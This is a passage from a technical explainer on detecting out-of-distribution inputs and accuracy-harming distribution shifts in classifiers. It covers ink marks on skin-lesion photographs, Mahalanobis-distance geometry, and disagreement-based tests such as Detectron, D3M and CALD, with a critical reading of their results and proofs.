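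But changing the question does not solve the detectors' problem, because distance from the training features does not measure correctness either. For example, the classifier cannot label any of the dogs correctly, yet their features are hard to distinguish from the training features. The reply works only if the features change whenever the classifier's answer becomes wrong.

### Excessive invariance

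Jacobsen and colleagues studied classifiers that break this condition. They use the term excessive invariance for a classifier that ignores a change to the correct answer. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of an image $x$, and a change $\Delta$ alters the correct answer but not the features, then

$$s(h(x+\Delta)) = s(h(x))$$

for any score $s$. No choice of distance, subspace or threshold can detect the change, because the detector receives exactly the same numbers before and after it.

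They trace the problem to the standard training loss, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. This could produce a melanoma classifier that responds only to darkness. If every melanoma in the training set is dark with a ragged border, and every mole is pale with a smooth one, the classifier can reach a very low loss using darkness alone. Ignoring the border then causes no errors on the training images, so training does almost nothing to correct the fault.

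Other networks keep the information but do not use it to classify the image. For example, in the invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues, combining internal variables from two images produced an image that looked like one of them but got the class probabilities of the other.

Even a detector that examines both the decisive and the insignificant parts would have difficulty with this mixture, because each part comes from an ordinary image and only the combination is unusual. The detector would have to compare the two parts, for instance by training a second classifier on the remaining variables and checking whether the two classifiers agree.

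## Ink marks on skin-lesion photographs

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion, or place a printed colour chart beside it, before they photograph it. A classifier trained on photographs without such marks may give an unreliable diagnosis for a marked image, so a detector should flag the image. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues tested 40 detectors on this problem. Most found marks coloured like a lesion more easily than marks in other colours. This is surprising because researchers usually assume that images get easier to detect as they become less like the training data.

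The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many did not notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are watching.

### The photographs and the marks

Anthony and colleagues trained networks on 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts to classify lesions as malignant or benign. The main results come from 25 ResNet18 networks trained with different random seeds and splits of the data.

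The researchers labelled the colours of the marks in 11,355 images. Of these, 2,358 are skin photographs with ink and 8,964 are skin photographs with colour charts. The rest show ink on pills and metal nuts. For the tests, the researchers left out images with marks in several colours and images with charts that cover 10% or more of the image, which detectors find easily whatever their colour.

They measured similarity by the distance between average colours. The average lesion is a reddish brown, with red, green and blue values of 176, 116 and 77 out of 255. Red, orange and yellow charts are within 90 units of that colour and count as similar, while blue, green, black and grey charts count as dissimilar. The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, since yellow is 86 units from the lesion colour and grey is 100. Red ink counts as similar, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar.

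Charts of different colours might also differ in other ways, such as their shape or the clinic that used them. The researchers therefore made counterfactual copies of the photographs by recolouring the charts. They turned the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average lesion colour, without changing their texture.

Of the 40 detectors, 17 are feature-based, such as Mahalanobis distance, and 13 are confidence-based and use the classifier's outputs or last hidden layer. Another five require changes to the classifier's training, and the remaining five use a separate model.

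### How much colour matters

Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.77 for red ink and 0.64 for the other inks. The gap was much smaller for charts, at 0.967 for lesion-like colours and 0.954 for the others. As expected, recolouring the lesion-like charts black lowered the AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938, and giving the other charts the lesion colour raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Since the charts were otherwise the same, colour must affect detection.

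Across ink and the original charts, AUROC averaged 7.1 points (0.071) lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones with feature-based detectors, and 1.5 points lower with confidence-based detectors. The table gives the average drop for each type of mark.

| Marks | Feature-based detectors | Confidence-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 12.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Colour charts | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
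| Recoloured charts | 3.7 points | 4.2 points |

The contrast between the two kinds of detector therefore comes entirely from ink, and the evidence on ink is limited. Only 22 photographs have red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. With so few images, a common approximation puts the AUROC's standard error at about 6 points, so the 13-point gap for Mahalanobis distance is only a little over two standard errors. Training 25 networks doesn't reduce this error, because all were tested on the same 22 photographs.

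The choice of settings may also have widened the gap. The researchers picked the best settings separately for each kind of mark, and for Mahalanobis distance this meant choosing among 66 layers of the network. A setting is more likely to score well by chance on 22 photographs than on 2,342. At some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

The results for pills and metal nuts mostly agree with those for skin, but they come from only 34 marked images. The supplement is also inconsistent about which ink is labeled similar to the metal of the nuts, with blue in one table and black in the results.

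### Darkening the heart in chest X-rays

A more controlled experiment used chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright. Anthony and colleagues trained a network on 5,213 X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart. They then added a square covering 1% of the image at a random position and varied its brightness. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell by an average of 6.3% as the square went from bright to dark.

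Next, they reduced the brightness of the heart to a third in every X-ray and trained new networks on the altered images. This reversed the pattern, making dark squares easier to detect than bright ones. The AUROC fell by an average of 4.3% as the square went from dark to bright.

The researchers chose the squares themselves, so this result doesn't depend on a few unusual photographs. It is good evidence that the object's appearance in the training images affects which marks a detector finds. The cause could be what the network learned to look for, but darkening the heart also changes how brightness varies across the training images, which could also affect the detector.

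Some detectors that don't use the classifier had similar gaps on the skin photographs. One of them, Deep SVDD, learns a compact description of the training images and flags images that don't fit it. The classifier's focus on the lesion can't explain why Deep SVDD is better at detecting ink in lesion-like colours, although any network trained on these photographs might become sensitive to reddish browns.

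### Accuracy on marks that are hard to detect

Failing to detect ink marks matters because the classifier was less accurate on photographs that contained them. Accuracy was about 20 points lower with purple ink than on familiar photographs, and about 9 points lower with black ink. Slides for *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* give an accuracy of 90.8% on familiar images and 74.3% on OOD images. The loss of accuracy for an ink colour was only weakly correlated (0.39) with how well Mahalanobis distance detected that colour.

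Purple ink is a harmful shift under Podkopaev and Ramdas's definition for any tolerance below 20 points. The ink may not cause the whole drop in accuracy, because the marked and unmarked photographs show different lesions. If doctors tend to mark lesions that are harder to diagnose, accuracy would be lower on those photographs even without ink. Removing the ink digitally and classifying the same lesions again would help separate the two causes.

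Anthony and colleagues also want detectors to flag some images that the classifier gets right. Ink can hide the part of a lesion that a diagnosis depends on, in which case a correct answer is a coincidence. This standard is stricter than accuracy because the image must still contain enough evidence for the answer.

### How Mahalanobis distance discounts a large change

The researchers' explanation for the colour gap starts from the way Mahalanobis distance treats directions of high variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared distance as a sum over the principal directions of the features:

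$$d^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Here $y_i$ is how far the image's features lie from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features along it.

Suppose that there are two directions, with variances of 100 and 1. Red ink moves the features 5 units from the mean along the first and 3 along the second. Purple ink moves them 15 units along the first and 1 along the second. The scores are

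$$\text{red: } \frac{5^2}{100} + \frac{3^2}{1} = 9.25, \qquad \text{purple: } \frac{15^2}{100} + \frac{1^2}{1} = 3.25.$$

Purple ink moves the features more than twice as far as red ink, but its score is only about a third as high. If the training features follow a normal distribution, about 1% of familiar images score higher than the red-ink image and about 20% score higher than the purple-ink one. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag the red-ink image but miss the purple-ink one.

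Anthony and colleagues tested whether colour differences lie along high-variance directions. They measured how well each principal direction separated similar marks from dissimilar ones, then compared this colour sensitivity with the direction's variance. In an early layer of the ResNet18, the rank correlation between the two was 0.47, so directions with higher variance tended to be more sensitive to the marks' colour.

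This correlation supports only part of the explanation. A direction can separate red ink from purple because purple ink moves the features a long way, as in the example, or because red ink does. If red ink moves them further, discounting the direction would make red ink, rather than purple, harder to detect.

The results for other detectors are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't divide by the variance, but its gap between red and other inks was 16 points, compared with 13 for Mahalanobis distance. The gap was 22 points for feature norm, which uses the length of the feature vector, and 27 for a variant, negative-aware norm. High-variance directions usually contribute a lot to a vector's length. A residual detector that completely ignores the directions of highest variance had a gap of only 8 points. Discounting may contribute to the gap for Mahalanobis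 distance, but something else must cause the gap for these other detectors.

### Removing five colour-sensitive directions

The researchers also tried to correct the problem by removing directions from the features. They call the removed directions the nuisance subspace. The method has three steps:

1. Use photographs with colour charts to find the five principal directions that best separate similar colours from dissimilar ones.
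2. Remove the part of every feature vector that lies along these directions. If the columns of $U$ are the five directions, the new features are $F_\perp = (I - UU^\top)F$.
3. Apply the detector to the new features.

The table gives the AUROC on photographs with ink before and after the removal. XOOD-M is a detector that uses extreme values of the network's activations.

| Detector | Red ink, before | Red ink, after | Other inks, before | Other inks, after |
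|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.758 |
| Feature norm | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.529 | 0.745 |
| Negative-aware norm | 0.756 | 0.753 | 0.485 | 0.768 |
| XOOD-M | 0.808 | 0.685 | 0.639 | 0.610 |

For the first three detectors, the gap almost disappeared because detection of the other inks improved. The gap also narrowed for XOOD-M, but only because it got worse at detecting red ink.

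The directions came from charts and the test used ink, so the correction works for more than one kind of mark. But it requires a collection of marked photographs with known colours, which a clinic would not have for a kind of mark it had never seen. The result also depends heavily on how many directions are removed. With Mahalanobis distance, removing two directions raised the AUROC for the other inks only to 0.670, and removing ten lowered it to 0.594. For red ink, removing ten lowered it to 0.537, close to chance. A clinic would have difficulty choosing five in advance.

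### Why removing discounted directions might help

If Mahalanobis distance already gives these directions little weight, it isn't obvious why removing them should help. In the two-direction example, removing the first direction makes purple ink harder to detect and red ink easier. The purple-ink image then scores 1, and the share of familiar images that score higher rises from 20% to 32%. The red-ink image scores 9, and the share that score higher falls from 1% to 0.3%. In the experiment, however, the purple, black and green inks became much easier to detect and red hardly changed.

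Removing directions can't increase a Mahalanobis distance if the detector recalculates the covariance from the remaining features, so the marked photographs can't have moved further from the training data. Detection must have improved because the scores of familiar images fell more than those of the marked photographs.

This could happen if purple ink leaves the features unusually close to the mean along the removed directions. Suppose it moves them 0 units along the first direction and 2 along the second. The score is 4 with or without the first direction, but removing that direction lowers the scores of familiar images, so the share of them that score higher than the purple-ink image falls from 14% to 5%. In this case, purple ink is hard to detect because it moves the features too little along the high-variance direction, not because the detector gives little weight to a large movement.

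Removing the directions may also have eliminated false alarms from a few familiar photographs, perhaps with odd lighting, that have extreme values along those directions. The best layer may have changed too after the removal, in which case the table compares detectors that use different features.

The results for the two norm detectors are easier to explain. These detectors usually flag an image as unfamiliar when its feature vector is short. If purple ink lengthens the vector along a high-variance direction, the image looks more familiar, and removing that direction corrects the error. This can't explain the result for Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance along each direction.

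A measurement from Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, could help to decide between these possibilities. They calculate how much more each direction contributes to the average score of OOD images than to that of ID images:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[y_i^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[y_i^2]}{\lambda_i}.$$

The calculation would need to cover each ink colour separately, at a fixed layer. Along the removed directions, $S_i$ should be positive if purple ink causes a large movement that the detector discounts, and negative if the ink leaves the features too close to the mean. If the problem is a few extreme familiar images, the contributions of familiar images should vary widely. The spread matters as well as the average, because Janiak and colleagues found that directions with a large average separation don't always give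 a low false-positive rate.

Another useful test would be to give the five directions more weight instead of removing them. This should improve detection of purple ink if they contain a strong signal that Mahalanobis distance discounts, and worsen it if they mostly contribute noise. Removing five random directions, or the five with the highest variance, would show whether colour sensitivity matters to the result.

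An earlier experiment suggests that removing discounted directions should change little. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used Mahalanobis distance to detect SVHN's house numbers. Leaving out the nine directions of highest variance changed the AUROC only from 0.939 to 0.941. They chose directions by variance, not by sensitivity to colour, so their result is compatible with the large improvement for ink, but that improvement still needs an explanation.

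### Training with altered colours

Anthony and colleagues also tried colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Light jitter hardly affected the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, but heavy jitter lowered it by 5.5 points.

The effects on detection were mixed. With light jitter, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.770 to 0.856 for red ink and from 0.636 to 0.709 for the other inks, so the gap between them grew slightly. For nearest-neighbour distance, the gap narrowed from 16 points to 13. For the detector that uses the largest class probability, the AUROC fell from 0.698 to 0.635 for red ink and rose from 0.687 to 0.718 for the others, so red ink became harder to detect than the others.

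Networks can learn to ignore harmless variation in their training data, but this version of jitter doesn't vary images the way ink does. It doesn't change hue, so it never turns brown skin purple or green, and it changes the whole image at once, while a stroke of ink changes only one part.

### Variance and relevance

The variance of the training data along a direction doesn't reliably show whether the direction matters to a task. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, a simple classifier that used only the nine directions of highest variance was right 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512, while one that used the other 503 was right 20.5% of the time. But in the ImageNet network that Zöngür and colleagues studied, the direction of greatest variance aligned most closely with one that has no effect on the class probabilities. In the skin network, high-variance directions tend to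 be sensitive to the colour of ink, which is weak evidence of whether a lesion is malignant.

Low variance is no better as a guide, because a low-variance direction that survives training may register a rare sign of disease.

The name "nuisance subspace" can mislead. A change along a nuisance direction, in the usual sense, leaves the correct answer unchanged. Anthony and colleagues define the subspace as a set of high-variance directions along which unfamiliar marks cause large changes, and in practice they select the five directions most sensitive to the marks' colour. Neither criterion requires that the correct answer stay the same. The selected directions could also vary with the lesion's colour, which may matter to the diagnosis.

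Shifting the features of familiar photographs along these directions would show whether the directions affect the classifier's output. Dermatologists would also have to judge whether the corresponding changes in a photograph alter the correct diagnosis. If the diagnosis would change, a detector that ignores these directions could miss a harmful shift in the lesions, even though it detects purple ink better.

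## Tests that look for lost accuracy instead of changed inputs

Most of the detectors described so far measure how unusual the inputs are. Several newer tests are designed to raise an alarm only when a model's accuracy falls. A simple identity shows why unusual inputs and lost accuracy do not always occur together.

Let the mistake region $M$ be the set of cases, each an input with its correct label, that a model gets wrong. If $p_0$ is the training distribution and $p_1$ the new one, the drop in accuracy is

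$$\Delta = p_1(M) - p_0(M),$$

which is the probability that the shift adds to the mistake region. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write this as an average over the training distribution:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[(r-1)\,\ell\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and $r = p_1/p_0$ is the factor by which a case has become more common. Cases that the model gets right have $\ell = 0$, so they contribute nothing, however much their frequency changes. (The second form applies only if every new case could also have occurred in training.)

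Suppose a melanoma classifier is wrong on every photograph with hair across the lesion and right on all others. The table gives the mix of photographs in training and at two clinics.

| Photographs | Classifier | Training | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light, no hair | Right | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Dim light, no hair | Right | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Hair across the lesion | Wrong | 10% | 10% | 20% |
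| **Accuracy** | | 90% | 90% | 80% |

At clinic A, 70% of the probability has moved from bright photographs to dim ones, but accuracy stays at 90%. At clinic B, only 10% has moved, all of it into the mistake region, and accuracy falls by 10 points. A test on the inputs would detect the harmless shift far more easily than the harmful one.

The 70% and 10% are total variation distances. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of cases. It is an upper limit on the change in accuracy, which can be much smaller.

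A monitor can't apply the identity directly to new, unlabeled data, because finding the mistakes requires labels. The tests below instead look for inputs on which other, equally good models would give different answers.

### Training models to disagree

Detectron, the test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, works as follows:

1. Record the original classifier's predictions on a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs.
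2. Train another classifier of the same design to give correct answers on the original training data and different answers from the original on the new batch.
3. Train further classifiers in the same way, each to disagree only on inputs where the earlier ones still agree with the original. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one of them gives a different answer.
4. Repeat the procedure with unseen inputs from the training distribution, and raise an alarm if the rate on the new batch is significantly higher.

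To make a classifier disagree, the method adds a loss that is low when the classifier spreads its probability over the other classes. If the original predicts class $c^*$ out of $N$, and the new classifier gives class $c$ the probability $\hat y_c$, the loss for that input is

$$-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq c^*} \log \hat y_c .$$

With three classes, a classifier that still gives the original classifier's choice a probability of 0.8 and the other two classes 0.1 each has a loss of 2.30. The loss falls to its minimum, 0.69, when the classifier gives those two classes a probability of 0.5 each.

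The method prioritizes agreement on the training data, because otherwise the new classifier could disagree with everything. It multiplies the disagreement loss by $1/(m+1)$ for a batch of $m$ inputs, so with 20 inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts 20/21 as much as one correct training answer.

The fourth step provides a baseline, because a flexible network can usually learn to disagree even on familiar inputs. The test measures the ensembles' disagreement on the same inputs they learn from, so it does not have to split a batch that may contain only ten inputs.

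### Why an invariance should prevent an alarm

Suppose that every classifier of a given design has the form $h(Ax)$, as in the earlier model where the output depends on only a few combinations of the input's coordinates. A shift $\delta$ with $A\delta = 0$ changes none of their outputs, so a classifier that disagrees with the original model on $x+\delta$ must also disagree with it on $x$. If $x$ resembles the training data, the requirement to agree on that data prevents both disagreements. Detectron should therefore not detect the shift, however large it is.

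An invariance learned from data can have the same effect. If the training photographs of each diagnosis cover a wide range of lighting, a classifier can't give different answers in dim light without losing training accuracy. Developers may also add variation by rotating or brightening training images. The new classifiers need to be trained with the same variation, or they could disagree with the original because they lack an invariance it has.

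Weight decay doesn't provide this protection. It can make the original classifier ignore a pixel that is black in every training image, but a new classifier can give that pixel a large weight without making any training errors. If a new camera produces a bright speck there, the speck can make the new classifier disagree with the original, and Detectron could raise an alarm even though the original's predictions haven't changed.

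However, Detectron can detect some harmful shifts that tests on the classifier's outputs miss. In the earlier example, a melanoma classifier relied on darkness, and its outputs had the same distribution at both clinics. A classifier that relied on the border instead would agree with it on every photograph from the first clinic and disagree on 200 of the 1,000 from the second. Detectron could find this second classifier if its training method can learn to use the border.

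### Disagreement and error

More disagreement on the new batch is evidence of a shift, but it doesn't show that the original classifier is wrong. When two classifiers give different answers, at least one is wrong, and it may be the new one. The theorem behind Detectron is only that a sufficiently reliable excess of disagreement implies a covariate shift.

Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg's disagreement discrepancy (2023) turns disagreement into an upper limit on the loss of accuracy. Let $D_0(f,h)$ and $D_1(f,h)$ be the shares of training and new inputs on which classifiers $f$ and $h$ disagree. If a rule $g$ gives the correct label in both distributions, the error rate of $f$ is its disagreement with $g$. The drop in accuracy is therefore

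$$D_1(f,g) - D_0(f,g) \;\le\; \max_h\,\big[D_1(f,h) - D_0(f,h)\big],$$

provided that the search over $h$ includes $g$. If the most discrepant classifier disagrees with $f$ on 5% of training inputs and 20% of new ones, accuracy has fallen by at most 15 points. It may not have fallen at all, so a high limit is a poor reason for an alarm.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to connect disagreement between classifiers to lost accuracy. (Viet Nguyen is also the first author of *When to Trust a PFN*.) They call a shift deteriorating if some classifier that does well on the training distribution disagrees with the original model more often on the new distribution. Their method, D3M, has a proven limit on false alarms for shifts that don't meet this definition. But a shift can increase disagreement without lowering accuracy,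 and the limit doesn't cover false alarms on those shifts.

One of their lemmas is meant to close this gap. Under the lemma, an increase in disagreement of at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$ implies lost accuracy, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance and $\epsilon$ is an error rate. However, no disagreement rate can change by more than the total variation distance, so the increase is at most $\kappa$ and no real shift can meet the condition.

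They also prove that the test can miss harmful shifts, however large the batch. The test compares the highest disagreement rate among good classifiers before and after the shift. Suppose that one classifier's disagreement with the original classifier falls from 12% to 3%, while another's rises from 2% to 10%. The highest rate has fallen from 12% to 10%, so the test does not flag the shift. Such a miss is less likely if the original classifier is accurate. If it and the alternatives are each wrong on at most 2% of training inputs, it can disagree with each of them on at most 4%.

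### Monitoring without the training data

Detectron must keep the training data and train new classifiers for every batch. In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) train a generative model that produces classifier weights directly. They report that it outperformed the closest comparable baseline at detecting harmful covariate shift.

D3M avoids training new classifiers by making the original classifier's last layer probabilistic, so that each input gets a normal distribution over the class scores instead of a single set of scores. D3M draws many sets of labels for a batch from these distributions and compares each set with the model's ordinary predictions. The test statistic is the highest disagreement rate across the sets. Before deployment, D3M computes this statistic for many batches of held-back familiar inputs. After deployment, it raises an alarm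 if a new batch's statistic exceeds, for example, 90% of those values.

D3M takes much less computation than Detectron, but it doesn't search for another consistent way to classify the data. It draws the label for each input independently, so the disagreement rate depends only on how uncertain the model is about each input. If the model is confident but wrong on a batch of inputs, the rate won't necessarily rise.

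Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three harmful shifts: heart-disease records from another hospital, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and lymph-node slides from another hospital. The table gives the share of batches each method detected at a 10% false-alarm rate. The third column shows black-box shift detection, the test on a classifier's outputs described earlier.

| Shift | Inputs per batch | Black-box shift detection | Detectron | D3M |
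|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| | 20 | 22% | 57% | 25% |
| | 50 | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7% | 37% | 40% |
| | 20 | 5% | 54% | 45% |
| | 50 | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Lymph nodes | 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% |
| | 20 | 38% | 100% | 93% |
| | 50 | 87% | 96% | 99% |

Both methods did much better than black-box shift detection on most of these small batches. D3M usually came close to Detectron but was less consistent. On the heart disease data with 50 inputs, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

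All three shifts in the table lowered accuracy, so it provides no evidence about benign ones. To study benign shifts, they used hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell and all the methods detected the shift.

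### CALD and tabular foundation models

*When to Trust a PFN* adapts the idea to tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables such as patient records. It tests TabPFN and TabICL, two prior-fitted networks (PFNs) whose developers train them once on millions of artificial tables. A hospital can then give the network its labelled records and new patients' unlabelled ones, and the network predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Training a second copy to disagree with the first would take too much computation to be practical.

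CALD (calibrated anchor-loss disagreement) temporarily changes the decoder, the small final part of the network that turns features into class scores. It uses an anchor set, a fixed group of labelled familiar records separate from those the network uses to make predictions.

1. Record the network's predictions on a batch of new, unlabelled records.
2. Adjust the decoder for 50 steps to reduce the sum of two losses. The anchor loss is low when the answers on the anchor set are correct, and the disagreement loss is low when the predictions on the new batch change.
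3. Record the final anchor loss and restore the original decoder.
4. Compare this loss with the losses from 50 earlier runs on batches of familiar records, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low.

A low loss on the anchor set is a warning sign here, although a low loss usually means that a model is doing well. The decoder can change its predictions on the new records and still improve on the anchor set if the two have very different features. If the new records resemble the anchor set, changing the predictions on one also changes them on the other, and the anchor loss stays high.

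The gradients of the two losses make this precise. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the anchor loss and $g_e$ that of the disagreement loss. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the anchor loss by about

$$-\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert^2 - \eta\, g_a\cdot g_e .$$

If $\lVert g_a\rVert^2 = 4$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the anchor loss falls by 0.04 when the gradients are perpendicular, but by only 0.01 when they conflict ($g_a \cdot g_e = -3$).

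The product $g_a \cdot g_e$ is an average over all pairs of one anchor record and one new record. Each pair contributes the product of two numbers. The first is positive if the two losses fall with similar changes in the class scores, and negative if they fall with opposite changes. The second is the dot product of the records' feature vectors. If both records look like healthy patients, their features are similar, but one loss falls when the score for "healthy" rises and the other falls when it drops, so the contribution is negative. If one record looks healthy and the other ill, the same change in the scores lowers both losses, but the features point in roughly opposite directions, so the contribution is again negative. The contribution is zero if the features are perpendicular.

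Nguyen and colleagues use this argument to prove a lower limit on the gap between the average anchor losses for familiar and unfamiliar batches. After $T$ steps, the gap is at least

$$T\eta(\gamma - \epsilon B)$$

minus a correction that is small when $T\eta$ is small. Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the conflict on familiar batches, $\epsilon$ is the largest cosine (ignoring sign) between the features of an anchor record and those of an unfamiliar one, and $B$ is a constant. The theorem guarantees a gap only if $\epsilon < \gamma/B$, so the features must be nearly perpendicular. They estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks, and none met the condition.

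They therefore measured the conflict directly, using one step size throughout. It was weaker on the shifted data in nine of the ten benchmarks, so the mechanism seems to operate more widely than the theorem guarantees. The effect was weakest or reversed on CIFAR-10 and heart disease, which also had almost no gap in anchor loss.

The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the theorem. With 50 calibration runs and a 5% test, CALD raises an alarm if the new loss is lower than the third-lowest calibration loss. If the new batch comes from the same distribution, its loss is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. The chance that it is one of the three lowest is 3/51, or 5.9%. The paper states a looser limit for $K$ calibration runs and a test at level $\alpha$:

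$$\alpha + \frac{1}{K+1},$$

which is 7% here. Neither figure limits alarms on benign shifts, because both assume that the distribution hasn't changed at all. They also require the developer to fix the step size in advance. In the main comparison, however, the researchers chose it separately for each dataset and model using known shifted data, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results.

### Results on 14 datasets

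The comparison covers seven datasets of tabular data and seven of images or text, which other networks first convert into lists of features. The researchers call a shift harmful if it lowered TabPFN's accuracy by more than 4.8 points, and benign otherwise. The table gives the share of batches of 128 records that each method classified correctly, with an alarm for a harmful shift and no alarm for a benign one. Each method's threshold is set to target a 5% false alarm rate on familiar data.

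| Dataset and shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Nearest neighbours | Largest class probability | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign: share silent** | | | | | |
| Adult: men to women | −9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes: emergency to planned admissions | −2.3 | 0% | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| Amazon: new reviewers | 1.5 | 78% | 78% | 92% | 87% |
| Credit: university to graduate school | 2.8 | 0% | 55% | 0% | 76% |
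| Folktables: another US state | 3.1 | 23% | 53% | 98% | 42% |
| Bank: before to after the 2008 crash | 4.4 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| CelebA: reversed link between hair colour and sex | 4.5 | 0% | 63% | 27% | 97% |
| **Average, benign** | | 14% | 45% | 47% | 57% |
| **Harmful: share detected** | | | | | |
| CivilComments: comments that mention identity groups | 7.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17: another hospital | 8.9 | 95% | 97% | 19% | 100% |
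| Waterbirds: mismatched backgrounds | 11.6 | 97% | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10: newly collected photographs | 12.4 | 10% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Heart disease: another hospital | 15.6 | 99% | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| PACS: photographs to art and sketches | 27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype: low to high elevation | 83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average, harmful** | | 86% | 95% | 77% | 95% |

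Nearest-neighbour distance flagged at least 95% of the batches in six of the seven harmful shifts, but it also flagged every batch in five of the seven benign ones. Its alarms show that the inputs changed but are little evidence of whether accuracy changed. CALD with TabICL did better on average for both kinds of shift.

CALD's advantage over simpler confidence scores is smaller. The largest class probability detected as many harmful shifts on average as CALD with TabICL, but raised no alarm on only 45% of benign batches, compared with 57% for CALD. CALD with TabPFN detected about the same share of harmful batches as GradOrth, a gradient-based score, but raised no alarm on only 47% of benign batches, compared with 64% for GradOrth. The paper's case for CALD often uses the better of its two versions on each dataset, a choice a hospital couldn't make without knowing which shifts were coming.

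The results also depend on the 4.8-point threshold, which estimates how large a drop could arise by chance with 1,280 records, not how much lost accuracy a user could accept. If a user could accept a drop of only two points, the measured drops on Credit, Folktables, Bank and CelebA would all count as harmful. CALD's alarms on Bank would then be correct, and it would have missed a harmful shift on CelebA with TabICL. Both networks also share the same labels for which shifts are harmful, although a shift that harms TabPFN may not harm TabICL.

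### False alarms on Bank and Diabetes

The Bank dataset records telephone sales calls. Its shift is from calls made in the summer of 2008 to calls made in the months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly. TabPFN's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 85.9%, just within the threshold.

CALD's alarms on Diabetes are harder to justify, because accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.9% when planned admissions replaced emergencies. The gap in anchor loss was 0.352 there with TabPFN, but only 0.069 on Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points. The size of CALD's signal therefore doesn't reliably show how harmful a shift is.

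The network was slightly more certain about the planned admissions than about the emergencies, so uncertain predictions didn't cause the alarm. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to a small change in the angle between the two gradients, whose initial cosine moved from −1.000 to −0.973. But the average squared length of the disagreement gradient also fell to 42% of its value on familiar data, or about 65% of the length. The change in angle weakens the conflict by roughly 3% and the change in length by roughly 35%, so the shorter gradient probably contributed more.

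A proposed second check raises an alarm only if the network's average confidence has also fallen. This can only remove alarms, so it can't make false alarms more common. But it would also suppress a correct alarm when the network is confidently wrong. The proof that the fall in confidence approximates the loss of accuracy assumes that the network's confidence is accurate on very unfamiliar data, which nobody can check without labels.

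### A boundary in two dimensions

A simpler experiment uses points in a plane, with a line separating two classes. Rotating the class boundary makes the model's answers wrong, but sliding all the points along the boundary does not, because no point crosses the line. The researchers matched the two changes by how far they moved the features.

CALD's AUROC was 0.5 without a shift and rose to 1.0 for the most harmful rotation. It stayed near 0.5 when the points slid by 0.7 standard deviations along the boundary. Slides of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations triggered alarms, although they did no harm.

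A geometric example suggests why. Suppose that the boundary is a vertical line, the familiar points are centred on it at height zero, and another model's boundary can be the same line tilted about that centre. To change the answer for a point one standard deviation to the side, the line must tilt by 55° if the point has moved up by 0.7 standard deviations, but by only 8° if it has moved up by 7.1. A 55° tilt would misclassify many familiar points, while an 8° tilt would affect few.

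The alarm for the long slide is reasonable as a warning about uncertainty. The training data contain almost no points at that height, so we can't tell from them whether the true boundary continues straight or bends. In this experiment it continued straight. Nguyen and colleagues explain their definition of a deteriorating shift similarly, as one after which the model's performance is uncertain.

### What a monitor can't learn from features

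*When to Trust a PFN* uses the accuracy identity to argue that no monitor based only on features can track harm perfectly. CALD's statistic responds to changes anywhere in the data, including among records the model classifies correctly, while accuracy depends only on the mistake region. This difference explains CALD's false alarms, but it doesn't rule out every other monitor.

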